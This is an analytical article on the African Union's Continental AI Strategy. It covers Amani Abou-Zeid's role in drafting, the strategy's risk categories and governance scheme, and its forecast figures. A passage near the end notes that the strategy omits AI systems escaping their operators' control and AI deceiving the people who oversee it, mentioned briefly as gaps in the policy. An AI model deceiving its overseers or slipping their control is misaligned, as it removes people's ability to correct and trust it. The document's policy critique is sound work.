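# Amani Abou-Zeid and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

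## Abou-Zeid's office and the official record of how the strategy was made

The Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy is the African Union's plan for developing, using and governing AI across Africa. It sets out fifteen areas for action and is not binding. The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, and its Executive Council, made up of ministers from those states, endorsed the strategy in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. The AU Commission, the Union's permanent executive staff, had prepared the text, and its Department of Infrastructure and Energy was responsible for the work. Amani Abou-Zeid led that department as commissioner from 2017 to early 2025.

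Abou-Zeid signed the strategy's foreword and announced its endorsement to the press. The African Union's minutes, declarations and drafts show that Egypt's government, a separate AU agency, UNESCO and several officials below her also helped make the strategy.

### The commissioner

Abou-Zeid is an Egyptian engineer who came to the Union from development finance. The Broadband Commission's *H.E. Dr. Amani Abou-Zeid*, a profile from early in her time in office, says she had spent more than thirty years in senior posts at bodies such as the African Development Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the US aid agency USAID, focusing on infrastructure and energy. The World Bank's *Amani Abou-Zeid*, a speaker page, adds a doctorate in social and economic development from Manchester and a master's in public administration from Harvard. She won her seat on the Commission in 2017, with a portfolio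 of energy, transport, tourism and ICT. Egypt nominated her again for the 2021 election (Egypt Today, 2021). She received votes from 50 of the 55 member states, according to Enterprise (2021), which cited a statement by CIB, the bank on whose board she sat. Her successor, Lerato Mataboge of South Africa, took the oath on 13 March 2025 (allAfrica, 2025). The FIA Foundation, a road-safety charity, has since listed Abou-Zeid under its governance (*H.E. Dr Amani Abou-Zeid*).

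### How a policy moves through the Union

After the Commission's staff draft a digital policy, experts from the member states review it. Their ministers then consider it in a standing committee, the Specialised Technical Committee on Communication and ICT (the ICT ministers' committee). The African Union's *The 5th Ordinary Session of the Specialized Technical Committee on Communication* (2023) lists the committee's functions, which include developing common African "e-strategies" and frameworks for harmonising ICT policy and regulation. Policies the ministers approve go to the Executive Council. It is then up to each state to incorporate the policy into its own strategies, laws and institutions, which the Union calls domestication.

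A commissioner's role comes early in this process. Her department drafts the text and runs the consultations, and she argues for the text when the ministers meet. The states make the decisions after that. At the committee's session in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, in October 2019, for example, Abou-Zeid pressed for a digital strategy that her department had drafted. According to the African Union's *Ministerial Report* (2019), the ministers praised the Commission for the initiative and then asked for more time. They kept the text open for comments until 8 November and gave the Commission one further week to finish it.

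A commissioner also cannot attach money or legal force to a policy by getting it endorsed. The African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees (STCs)* (2024), which covered the ICT ministers' work, begins with a general condition that the decisions that follow "should not bear any financial, legal and structural implications" for the Union. The Executive Council set this condition in February 2024 and repeated it in July, in the same decision that endorsed the AI strategy. The budget the Council approved in July, printed in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024), gives an idea of how little money the Commission controls. Of the $161.2 million planned for programmes in 2025, international partners were to supply $140.0 million and member states' regular contributions $11.6 million.

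### Two earlier policies

In Sharm El Sheikh, the ministers discussed the Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa, which covers 2020 to 2030 and which the AI strategy later built on. In the African Union's *2019 Sharm El Sheikh Declaration* (2019), whose published text is still headed "Draft", they asked member states to promote and implement the strategy, once adopted, as the continent's common digital agenda. They also told the Commission to find the money and draw up an implementation matrix. The Executive Council endorsed the strategy in 2020. One of its more concrete recommendations is that states modernise their identity systems and offer digital IDs that work with one another, which the Union regards as a building block for a single digital market.

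Abou-Zeid's part in this policy is fairly well documented. According to the minutes, she urged the ministers to adopt a comprehensive strategy as a "blueprint and master plan" for the African economy and society, and closed the session with remarks on the consensus behind it. When she won her second term, the Africa-EU Energy Partnership's *Congratulations* (2021) listed the strategy among the initiatives whose launch she had led. That description seems fair, since she argued for the text in public and her staff wrote it.

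The ministers ordered the Data Policy Framework at the same 2019 session, with a deadline of 2021, and the Union adopted it in February 2022. It guides states in building national data systems that get economic value from data, harmonizing their data rules, and letting data cross borders. In February 2024 the Executive Council endorsed an implementation plan and a tool for states to assess their own capacity, and asked the Commission to help states adopt the framework at the national level. The African Union names no individual in its 2023 summary of the framework. Abou-Zeid held the ICT portfolio throughout, which is almost the only evidence of her own part in it.

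### Sharm El Sheikh and the working group

The ministers first took up AI at that same session in October 2019, which 38 member states attended. Amr Talaat, Egypt's minister of communications and information technology, gave the keynote. According to the African Union's minutes, he spoke of AI's transforming power and called for an African expert working group to develop a common approach to it, along with a framework for building skills and capacity. Abou-Zeid also spoke at the opening. The two paragraphs on her speech in the minutes cover the Commission's past ICT programmes, connecting every African citizen before 2030, and the digital strategy, but do not mention AI.

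The ministers took up Talaat's idea in their declaration. The working group was to study three things:

- the creation of a common African stance on AI;
- a capacity-building framework for the whole continent;
- an AI think tank, which would assess projects and recommend some for collaboration, in line with the UN's development goals and Agenda 2063, the Union's own long-term development plan.

It was one of about thirty requests, several of them about post offices and spectrum. The African Union (2019) led its press release that day with the digital strategy and a communications strategy.

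The African Union's documents differ on who was supposed to set up the group. Its declaration lists the request among those addressed to member states. Five years later, the Commission's staff wrote in the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) that the ministers had asked the Commission to do it. The final strategy names member states again. The African Union's *Multistakeholder Consultative Sessions on the Development of a Continental Strategy* (2024), an invitation to consultations, says the Commission "established and operationalized" the group. The differences may be no more than careless drafting, but they affect who gets credit. The group would be mainly Egypt's achievement if states formed it at Egypt's suggestion, but Abou-Zeid's department would share the credit if the Commission formed it.

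Egypt appears to have played a leading role in the group's early work. Golestan Radwan, the Egyptian minister's adviser on AI, told a Cairo trade conference that Egypt had proposed the group, according to Egypt Independent. The group met in Cairo on 3 and 4 December 2019. DataGuidance's *African Bodies* calls this the first session and says the members discussed Egypt's proposal for a continental strategy and a unified position. They also compared approaches in Ethiopia, Cameroon, Uganda, Algeria and Egypt. Intelligent CIO Africa's *Egypt hosts second meeting of African AI Working Group* instead calls the December 2019 session a "first consultative meeting", and counts an online session in February 2021 as the first meeting and a later gathering in a Cairo palace as the second. The early meetings produced a common position paper on Africa's priorities in AI.

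Egypt was well placed to get what it wanted in 2019. Its president chaired the Union that year, and it hosted the ministers' session at which it became chair of their committee for two years. South Africa was pushing too. When Cyril Ramaphosa took over as the Union's chair in February 2020, he called for an Africa AI forum in his acceptance speech, ITWeb reported.

### Two continental strategies at once

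From 2022 AUDA-NEPAD, the Union's development agency, which is separate from the Commission, was also writing an AI strategy. It works with an advisory panel on emerging technologies that has nine expert members (AUDA-NEPAD, 2024). The agency's experts began a series of writing workshops in Dakar in May 2022. Early the next year they met in Kigali to finish what the agency was already calling the "AU-AI Continental Strategy". Under the timetable in AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence is at the core of discussions in Rwanda* (2023), member states would then review the draft, and heads of state would launch the adopted version at the Union's summit in January 2024. A further "finalisation" workshop followed in Addis Ababa in August 2023, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence Experts envision a transformative future for Africa* (2023).

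Three months later the Commission presented the ICT ministers with a draft conceptual framework for a continental AI strategy. In its notes for that session, the African Union wrote that the process of developing a strategy "started" with this framework. The notes mention the working group's objectives but not the agency's eighteen months of workshops. Lazzaro (2023), reporting for Fortune, described the framework as central to the three days of expert meetings held before the ministers met.

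The agency did publish its text, but as a draft white paper and roadmap rather than a strategy. Research Professional News' *Experts call for thoughtful regulation* dates the release to February 2024. More than fifty experts contributed, according to AUDA-NEPAD's *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa*, and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) supported the work. By then the agency was asking for a continental strategy instead of supplying one. IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence* says the two papers "call for a continent-wide strategy". But the text of AUDA-NEPAD's *Roadmap* still refers to the document as "This Continental Strategy".

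The Union had two drafting efforts with nearly the same title, and it chose the Commission's. No reason appears in the published decisions. The agency still had some part in the final strategy. Three of its staff are listed among the contributors, and the Commission counts it as a member of the task force that guided the work.

### From framework to endorsement

The Executive Council endorsed the Commission's conceptual framework on 14–15 February 2024. In one line, which also covered a cybersecurity strategy, it asked the Commission to "expedite" the AI strategy and its implementation roadmap. It also wanted an African Digital Compact, a statement of the Union's common position on digital development. The compact was meant as Africa's contribution to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members were then negotiating for their Summit of the Future in September 2024. The Council told the Commission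 to convene the ICT ministers in the first half of the year to approve the African compact, and the AI strategy went to the same meeting.

In March, a meeting in Paris with the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, helped African countries draft the strategy, according to Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts 2nd Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. From 19 to 24 April, the Commission held open online consultations on four themes: opportunities, risks, capabilities and cooperation. Each theme got half an hour of panel discussion and an hour of questions, and written comments were due by 25 April. Two weeks later, on 9 and 10 May, Abou-Zeid's department ran an online workshop to validate a complete draft, according to the African Union's *Validation Workshop of The Draft Continental Strategy On Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). That left little time to consider comments from across the continent,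 although the framework of the previous November had already settled much of the outline.

Between May and July, the number of action areas rose from fourteen to fifteen because information integrity and media literacy got an area of their own. The executive summary in the May draft listed "promoting gender equality and empowering women and girls" and freedom of expression among AI's potential benefits, and it called for start-ups to carry out human rights due diligence. The July summary omits these passages, though it still mentions gender equality elsewhere. Nobody has put on record who made the cuts. Member states had the text in front of them during this period, so some of the final wording may not have been the department's choice, let alone the commissioner's.

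More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June and unanimously endorsed both documents, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). Abou-Zeid opened the ministers' part of the meeting with a speech recommending the strategy. The chair, Lesotho's minister Nthati Moorosi, raised the "alignment problem", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, which seldom comes up in AU documents. She asked that the world take Africa's needs into account when addressing it.

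The Executive Council met in Accra on 18 and 19 July. Abou-Zeid announced at a news briefing on the 19th that it had approved the strategy, as Godwill Arthur-Mensah of the Ghana News Agency reported in *AU Executive Council approves Artificial Intelligence Strategy for Africa*. In an interview the same day, quoted in CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024), she said the Council had approved it "yesterday", which would make it the 18th. The Council asked member states to support the implementation of both documents, have their UN missions argue for the compact, take part in global talks on AI governance and promote the strategy there, and ensure access to energy. It asked the Commission to organise an African conference on AI in 2025, develop AI strategies for sectors such as health and agriculture, and send both texts to the UN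 Secretary-General. It called on development banks, partners and the private sector for funding.

### Who started it

A speaker biography from an energy conference, CERAWeek's *H.E. Dr. Amani Abou-Zeid*, states that she "launched Africa's Digital Transformation, Artificial Intelligence" and other initiatives. This is accurate if "launched" means that she presented the finished strategy to the public, but the 2019 minutes are evidence against the reading that she started the effort. They attribute the proposal to Talaat and were written when nobody had much reason to dispute who deserved credit.

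Talaat's later account also seems to overstate Egypt's role. In November 2024, at the second of the meetings with the OECD, he said that Egypt had led a coalition of about twenty African countries in developing the strategy. Egypt chairs the working group, but the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists more than forty contributors in its acknowledgements, and eleven of them come from that group. The others include staff of Commission departments, regional economic communities, the African Development Bank and UN agencies, as well as Lishan Adam, Linda Bonyo and Rachel Adams, three experts whom the Commission lists without an institution.

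On the same page, the Commission writes that it prepared the strategy under the "leadership and guidance" of Abou-Zeid and two officials below her: Kamugisha Kazaura, the director of infrastructure and energy, and Waleed Hamdi, who headed the Information Society Division. Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, oversaw the coordination of the technical team. The Commission also thanks UNESCO for technical support. In the May draft, it had thanked UNESCO for "Technical and Financial support" and named no individuals.

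A line like "leadership and guidance" is weak evidence of Abou-Zeid's involvement, because acknowledgements in official documents tend to follow rank. A commissioner would get the same wording whether she had read every draft or none. Amazouz's credit is more informative because it is for a specific task. The minutes reliably show who made a proposal in the room, but they condense whole speeches into a paragraph or two and leave out whatever happened beforehand. Abou-Zeid is Egyptian, Egypt had put her forward for her post, and she shared a platform with Talaat on the day he made his proposal, so it would not be surprising if the two offices had discussed it first. No document shows that they did, and the proposal could just as easily have come from Talaat's ministry, which had its own adviser on AI.

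The better case for Abou-Zeid's influence comes from 2023 and 2024. The Commission wrote its own conceptual framework even though AUDA-NEPAD already had a draft, and the Council endorsed a full strategy five months after requesting it. The Council had asked for speed, and the UN summit in September set a deadline. But a commissioner can decide what her department drafts and how fast, so Abou-Zeid is the person most likely to have made those choices.

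## What the strategy says about risk, safety and governance

The July 2024 text is 63 pages long, most of them about increasing the use of AI in Africa. Of its fifteen action areas, the first is governance, the tenth is ethics and the eleventh is technical standards for safety and security. Most of the others concern the use of AI in government, business, farming, health and schools, or the data, skills and money this would require. The action areas are grouped under broader "focus areas", of which there are five in the executive summary and six in the body, where governance and regulation have their own.

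### Four groups of risk

The African Union sorts the risks of AI into four groups:

- Environmental risks, such as data centres drawing fresh water for cooling in regions that are already short of it.
- System-level risks, which come from a system or its data. A model trained on biased data can discriminate, for example, and one that collects personal data can violate people's privacy.
- Structural risks to the economy and society, such as job losses from automation, wider gaps between men and women, and the AI divide.
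- Risks to African values. AI companies may appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge, and disinformation or technology from abroad may weaken democracy and national sovereignty.

These four groups show who or what might be harmed, but not how badly. The EU's AI Act instead grades uses of AI by severity. It bans a few, puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves most of the rest alone. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) contrasts the AU's "African-centric" approach with the EU's risk-based one. That contrast fits the four groups but overstates the difference, because the AU also recommends "risk-based regulations" at national and regional level. However, the AU doesn't indicate which uses would count as high risk. A ministry drafting a law would have to look elsewhere for that, and the strategy points to the EU, Canada and the UK as possible models.

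The AU classifies cyberattacks, weapons and accidents in critical infrastructure separately from the four groups, in a section some thirty pages later.

### The governance scheme

The AU wants governance to have several tiers, with continental, regional and national bodies each doing part of the work. It sets out five activities, roughly in the order a government would take them up:

1. Apply the laws that already exist, and amend them where they do not cover harms from AI. The list includes data protection, cybersecurity, consumer protection, competition, intellectual property and the protection of whistleblowers.
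2. Look for gaps. The AU's examples are labour protection for gig workers, standards for public bodies that buy AI systems, and the approval of AI as a medical device.
3. Write a national AI strategy, after open public consultation, that fits the country's development priorities.
4. Assess AI systems for their actual and potential effects, with tools such as UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, and consult the communities affected.
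5. Keep doing research, led by Africans, on new risks and on whether the rules are working.

Starting with existing law makes sense because many countries already have some. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. They also warn that enforcement is weak, which is a problem because the scheme's first step depends on it. Fewer countries had reached the third step. An annex to the strategy lists six with a stand-alone AI strategy in mid-2024: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

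The strategy also proposes independent national institutions to oversee the use of AI, enforce standards and give people a way to seek redress. Public registers would list the AI systems in use in each country, the groups they may affect, any incidents, and how to complain. The strategy also proposes "bounty contests" and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail so that its developers can fix the faults. It presents these as ways for citizens to find biases and "high-risk issues". An advisory board would give the AU and its members research and technical help.

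The most ambitious proposal is a regional AI Ethics Board, independent of governments and developers, which would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant potential effects on African societies. Very few governments review AI systems before anyone builds them, so this would be a strong power if the board had it. But the text sets no threshold for "large-scale", doesn't require groups to apply and gives the board no power to refuse. It's also unclear who would apply, because Africa had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023, according to the AU, so the developers of the largest systems are nearly all elsewhere. The board could be useful for a university consortium training a model on health records from several countries, for example, but it would have little power over an American or Chinese company.

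### What "safe and secure" means

Section 2.4.4.2, "Addressing AI Safety and Security", is about two pages long. It opens by defining AI systems as safe and secure if unauthorised or malicious people cannot get into them, no data breaches occur, and operators quickly find, fix and isolate any breaches that do occur.

The AU strategy treats AI safety and AI security as one thing, but its definition covers only information security. Segun and colleagues use "AI safety" for preventing any unintended harm from AI, and "AI security" for the narrower job of protecting models, data and infrastructure from attack. Under the AU's definition, a diagnostic tool that regularly missed tuberculosis in rural patients would count as safe as long as nobody had hacked it.

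The rest of the section is broader than its definition. The AU brings in disinformation, hate speech, gender-based violence and illegal surveillance, and asks for continuous assessment of the risks from machine learning. It then lists three classes of threat:

- digital threats, such as cyberattacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images;
- threats to political systems and societies, such as fake media that erode trust in government;
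- physical threats, as generative AI becomes part of critical infrastructure and military systems.

The list comes nearly word for word from the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which the AU cites in a footnote. Such borrowing is normal in policy documents, and the AU's additions indicate some of its priorities. It added gender-based violence and illegal surveillance to the digital threats. It also added military systems to the physical threats, although the UK paper had explicitly excluded military uses.

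The borrowing also has drawbacks. The UK government limited its analysis to the period up to 2025, the year the AU's strategy starts. (The AU's footnote drops the word "to" from the title, so it reads like an assessment for 2025.) The AU's text leaves out the British analysts' warning that generative AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The analysts thought other barriers, such as obtaining materials, would remain but were falling.

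The annex belonged to a set of papers that the UK government published ahead of its AI Safety Summit in 2023. The main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, dealt with the most capable general-purpose models and did not represent official policy. According to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the paper covered "societal harms, misuse and loss of control". The Commission's drafters cited an annex to this paper but wrote nothing about loss of control themselves. There is no record of whether they considered the subject and left it out, or only used the annex.

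### Conflict and escalation

Besides autonomous weapons, the African Union describes how AI systems could escalate a conflict by wrongly predicting one. Suppose one state's system forecasts an attack by a neighbour that has no such plans, and the state moves troops to the border. The neighbour's system treats those troops as a sign of a coming attack, so the neighbour mobilises too. The original forecast now looks correct, and both states keep increasing their military readiness in response to each other.

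The harm in this sequence comes from an ordinary error in a system that people trust too much, not from a break-in or stolen data, so it falls outside the section's own definition of safety. The sequence is also the closest the AU gets to the concerns of researchers who study accidents with advanced AI. The AU calls for more research and more African participation in international talks on military AI, but it does not propose a rule to prevent the harm, such as requiring a person to check a forecast before anyone acts on it.

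### The remedies

The AU proposes three new bodies or events in this area:

- a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, which would analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure;
- an expert group to assess AI's impact on peace and security, which the Union has since set up in some form;
- an annual conference on AI safety and security in Africa.

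The AU also asks states to upgrade their cybersecurity, update their rules on child online safety and train police to deal with AI. In the executive summary, it calls for "innovative and agile" regulation of the safety and security of "advanced and complex" AI systems, without specifying what the regulation should contain.

The eleventh action area is supposed to provide for technical standards on safety and security, but none of the actions listed there is to write a standard. The governance section adds little on the subject beyond a general line about practical tools and standards for developing and deploying AI.

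In a May 2024 draft, the African Union recommended effective regulation of AI-based surveillance, particularly where it compromises the work of people who defend others' rights. By July it had removed this recommendation, though it still listed illegal surveillance as a threat. That wording leaves out any surveillance that a government has made legal. The removal seems a significant loss, because governments often do the surveillance themselves. Segun and colleagues report that activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe fear the misuse of facial recognition cameras, and that Ugandan police credited theirs with helping to catch more than 836 suspects.

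### Existential risks and human control

The phrase "existential risks" appears once in the strategy, in the section on Africa's part in global AI governance. The African Union recommends that the AU Commission coordinate and lead Africa's participation in debates on AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It does not define either kind of risk. In the field, an existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

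The May draft gave the diplomatic job of representing Africa's position on existential risks to a new "African Alliance on AI", a political bloc of high-level representatives from member states and regional communities. The final version gives it to the Commission, supported by a coordination mechanism that the Commission would oversee. This put Abou-Zeid's own institution in charge of the subject, at least on paper. But the strategy doesn't require anyone to study these risks, or to decide what Africa's position should be, before the Commission represents it. The nearest thing to a research mandate is a request that the Commission assess the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI to African people and "their futures". That wording is broad enough to include extreme risks, but officials could easily leave them out.

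The AU cites a resolution that is firmer on human control. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which is the Union's human rights body and separate from the AU Commission, adopted Resolution 473, the *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study*, in February 2021. In it, the African Commission calls on states to keep all AI with "far reaching consequences for humans" under "meaningful human control", and proposes codifying this as a human rights principle.

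The idea came from the debate on weapons. In 2015 the same body wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets should be subject to meaningful human control. The resolution extends this well beyond weapons, to any AI, robot or other new technology with serious consequences.

In the strategy, the AU paraphrases the original as saying that states should "maintain human control over AI". This leaves out the word "meaningful", which matters because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's choice of target, and no way to check it, is in control only in a formal sense. The paraphrase also drops the original's limit to AI with far-reaching consequences, so it is broader as well as vaguer. The bigger problem is that it appears as background, in a list of earlier African initiatives. No recommendation in the strategy takes it up, so a state could carry out every action in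 the text without adopting a rule on human control.

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights also promised a study that would develop guidelines and norms. It released the draft, *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), for public comment on 8 April 2025, according to ICNL (2025), a non-profit that works on laws affecting civil society. That was more than four years after Resolution 473 and nine months after the strategy, so the draft came too late to shape the strategy. The Commission has also cited the resolution in a submission to the UN on military AI.

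### What is missing

The strategy does not cover three subjects that are central to research on advanced AI. It does not discuss loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. It discusses people deceiving other people with deepfakes and false news, but not AI systems deceiving the people who oversee them. It also has no provision for testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack on their own.

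The red-teaming proposed by the African Union could include tests for dangerous capabilities, though the AU mentions it mainly in connection with bias. The proposed ethics board could ask developers for such tests. The AU also notes that AI systems may not be able to explain their decisions, and it wants them to be explainable, which would help with any kind of oversight.

In an annex to the May draft, the African Union defined "strong AI" as a system that can perform the full range of human cognitive tasks, and added that none existed yet. Most of these worries are about that sort of system, but the July text has only a general definition of AI.

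### Should present harms come first?

The AU's choice of priorities is easy to defend because many of the harms on its lists are already happening, and governments can recognize them without a theory of superintelligence. Segun and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election. They also cite research by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru on software that misidentified the gender of 0.8% of light-skinned men and 34.7% of dark-skinned women. Such errors would be a problem if a government bought the software for its police.

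African governments also have more power over these harms. They can decide what their police buy, how banks use credit scores and whether schools teach in local languages, but they have very little say over how a company in California trains its next model. Segun and colleagues cite figures that put Africa's share of the world's supercomputers below 1%, and point out that this makes it hard for African groups to run complex evaluations of the most capable models. Exclusion is also a harm. If Africans lack the data, computing power and skills to build AI, they will depend on systems designed for other people, and may lose outsourced work to automation without getting much in return.

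Countries that don't build advanced AI are still exposed to its risks. About 40% of Africans were online in 2023, according to the African Union, and they use models developed abroad. A model that helped someone engineer a pathogen, or that escaped its developers' control, would be dangerous in Lagos whoever had trained it. Segun and colleagues similarly call the risks of frontier models universal, though unequal in their effects. Few African governments were addressing these risks. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which Segun and colleagues draw on, found activity on AI safety, accuracy and reliability, by governments or other groups, in eleven of 41 African countries (26.8%). Only Kenya had all three kinds of activity that the index counts: government frameworks, government actions and work outside government. The data end in November 2023, so they describe the situation the strategy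 was meant to improve.

Loss of control seems to be overlooked well beyond the Commission. Segun and colleagues' own paper has a section headed "militarization, abuse and loss of control", but it covers drones, mercenaries, terrorist propaganda and the hijacking of weapons, not AI systems acting against their operators. They do propose an African AI Safety Institute that would seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.

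The two priorities compete less than they might seem to. The AU already wants standards for the public procurement of AI. The strategy could have added that states should ask suppliers for the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities before buying. This would have taken one paragraph and required no supercomputers. The case for putting present harms first justifies spending most of the money and staff on them, but it doesn't explain why the strategy omits other risks entirely.

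### Timetable, owners and money

The AU plans to carry out the strategy between 2025 and 2030, after preparatory work in 2024. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, will start all the activities, focusing on governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. After a review in 2027, the second phase will begin the "core projects" in 2028, almost four years after the Executive Council endorsed the strategy.

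Few of the commitments on risk and governance have both an owner and a date of their own:

| Commitment | Named owner | Date of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | AU Commission | None |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | AU Commission | Yearly, with no start date |
| Expert group on peace and security | AU Commission | None |
| Leading Africa's part in debates on existential risks | AU Commission | None |
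| National AI strategies | Member states | 2025–2026 |
| Regulation of advanced AI systems | Member states | None |
| AI advisory board | None | 2025–2026 |
| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | None | 2025–2026 |
| Regional AI Ethics Board | None | None |
| Public registers of AI systems | None | None |
| Mid-term review | None | 2027 |

None of them has a budget. The May draft referred to an appendix with targets, a schedule and costs, and put the total requirement at "ZZZ million", a placeholder. In July the African Union dropped the appendix and the placeholder, and asked the Commission to write an implementation plan instead and to find "innovative financing mechanisms". It also called for a regional fund for responsible AI and two forums on financing. The draft had set the forums for early 2025 and 2027, but under the final text they can take place at any time between 2025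 and 2030.

Some of this vagueness was probably unavoidable, because the Executive Council had endorsed the strategy on the condition that it carried no financial implications for the Union. But it meant that when Abou-Zeid had about eight months left in office, the main choices about what to do first, who would do it and who would pay had not been made.

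## What Abou-Zeid has said about AI

Abou-Zeid's recorded statements on AI are few and short. Nearly all date from June 2024 to February 2025, her last nine months as commissioner. For most of them, the African Union's press office chose which few sentences to quote in a press release. The table also includes two earlier remarks on digital policy because her later argument about AI developed from them.

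| Date | Occasion | Form of the record |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Transform Africa Summit, Zimbabwe | Paraphrase in a news report |
| Apparently November 2023 | Before a meeting of ICT ministers | Paraphrase in a news report |
| June 2024 | ICT ministers' session, online | Quotations and paraphrase in a press release |
| July 2024 | Foreword to the strategy | Text she signed |
| July 2024 | Briefing at the AU's mid-year meeting | One general quotation in a news report |
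| August 2024 | Meeting on national AI policies | Speech read out by Waleed Hamdi, quoted in a press release |
| September 2024 | Broadband Commission, New York | Quotation in a press release |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Quotations in a press release |

Some of the wording is probably not her own, which is normal for a senior official with a staff. In June 2024 she told the ICT ministers that AI was "a driving force" for positive change, economic growth and social progress, according to the African Union. The foreword she signed a month later uses the same phrase, and the strategy's introduction repeats almost the whole sentence. The statements are therefore better evidence of her public position than of what she personally thought about AI.

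### From internet access to AI

At the Transform Africa Summit, a conference on digital policy, Abou-Zeid spoke about internet access. According to CSR Egypt, she called digital links pivotal to the African Continental Free Trade Area, the agreement to create a single African market. She also praised Egypt for extending high-speed networks to its villages and warned that the gap between men and women online would keep women from the benefits.

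According to CSR Egypt, she said that 45% of Africa's internet users were men and 34% were women. Those figures leave out a fifth of users, so she almost certainly meant that 45% of African men and 34% of African women were online.

She argued, apparently later that year, that any digital strategy must begin with the people it is meant to serve. CGTN Africa's *AU official calls for additional investments in Africa's digital technology* paraphrases her as saying that mobile money, e-commerce and online learning could create opportunities if their designers had African users in mind. She also asked for investment in infrastructure and skills. Most of her later remarks about AI apply the same argument.

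### AI as a force for development

In the foreword, Abou-Zeid writes that AI can create industries and jobs, generate businesses for women and young people, and help with urgent problems in health care, farming, education and finance. She gives no examples or numbers.

Hamdi, who ran the Information Society Division in Abou-Zeid's department, read out her August 2024 speech on her behalf. Bekele-Thomas (2024) greets Abou-Zeid by name in *AI for Good in Africa*, a keynote for what was probably the same meeting, in Addis Ababa on 21 August, so the organisers may have expected Abou-Zeid in person. Her speech, as quoted by the African Union (2024), said that Google had reported a 270% rise in AI-related searches in Africa over the past year, and that 27% of Kenyans used ChatGPT every day. She credited the second figure to Stanford's AI Index, but it seems too high for a whole population and more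 likely describes survey respondents. Both figures measure interest in AI and don't show that it has made anybody healthier or better off.

The African Union's press release from Paris, *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025), credits AI tools with a 30% increase in productivity for more than 33 million smallholder farmers. A gain on that scale would be one of the most important development results in years, but the release cites no study for it. The claim appears in the release's own text, not in Abou-Zeid's quoted remarks.

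### The $1.5 trillion forecast

The same release, an announcement about Abou-Zeid, opens with a forecast that AI could add up to $1.5 trillion, or 6% of Africa's GDP, by 2030. The forecast is not a quote from her, but the figure also appears, without the date, in the strategy whose foreword she signed.

The $1.5 trillion and 6% figures can't both be right, because Africa's GDP would have to be $25 trillion. Elsewhere in the strategy, the African Union puts the combined GDP of the free trade area at about $3.4 trillion. Six percent of that is only about $200 billion, and $1.5 trillion is about 44% of it. Economic growth doesn't explain the difference, since $1.5 trillion would still be about a third of Africa's output in 2030 if its economies grew by 5% a year from 2024.

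The strategy cites *Sizing the prize*, a 2017 study by the consultancy PwC, which estimated that AI could make the world economy 14% larger in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. PwC rated nearly 300 uses of AI and fed the results into a model of how industries in 140 countries trade with one another. The study groups Africa with Oceania and "other Asian markets" and estimates a gain of $1.2 trillion for the whole group, or 5.6% of GDP, which implies a combined economy of about $21 trillion.

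The African Union's 6% looks like PwC's 5.6%, rounded up and applied to Africa alone. The $1.5 trillion is harder to trace. Somebody may have taken a tenth of PwC's world total, or $1.57 trillion, and paired it with the percentage for the regional group. The software company SAP has used a similar calculation. It estimated that Africa would gain $1.5 trillion by capturing 10% of the global AI market, according to Press Portal's *SAP Highlights Africa's Potential to Capture 10 Percent of Global AI Market* (2025). But SAP's estimate appeared a year after the strategy, so this explanation is only a guess.

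Other organisations have repeated the numbers too. *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (Ecofin Agency, 2024) reports that Google's director for West Africa used the $1.5 trillion figure in October 2024, and that UNDP, citing PwC, had put the gain at about $1.2 trillion. UNDP's number does appear in PwC's study, but as the combined gain for Africa, Oceania and much of Asia.

PwC called its results the potential "size of the economic prize" and warned readers not to treat them as a growth forecast, since trade policy, financial crises or other shocks could offset the gains. It also expected developing countries to gain less than others because they would adopt AI more slowly.

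Newer estimates still differ widely. The African Development Bank expects AI to add up to $1 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2035, nearly a third of the continent's current annual output, according to WeeTracker's *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025). PwC's later report, *Value in Motion*, puts the boost at 4.9 percentage points by the same year, as ITWeb reported. The bank's figure is several times larger as a share of the economy, even allowing for growth by 2035.

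In the strategy's introduction, the African Union is more candid: "Evidence on the social and economic impact of AI on Africa is lacking." It then roughly calculates that Africa would gain between $110 billion and $220 billion a year if it captured 5% of the worldwide gains from generative AI estimated by the consultancy McKinsey. That share is generous for a continent that produces about 3% of the world's output, but the African Union states the assumption, so readers can change it.

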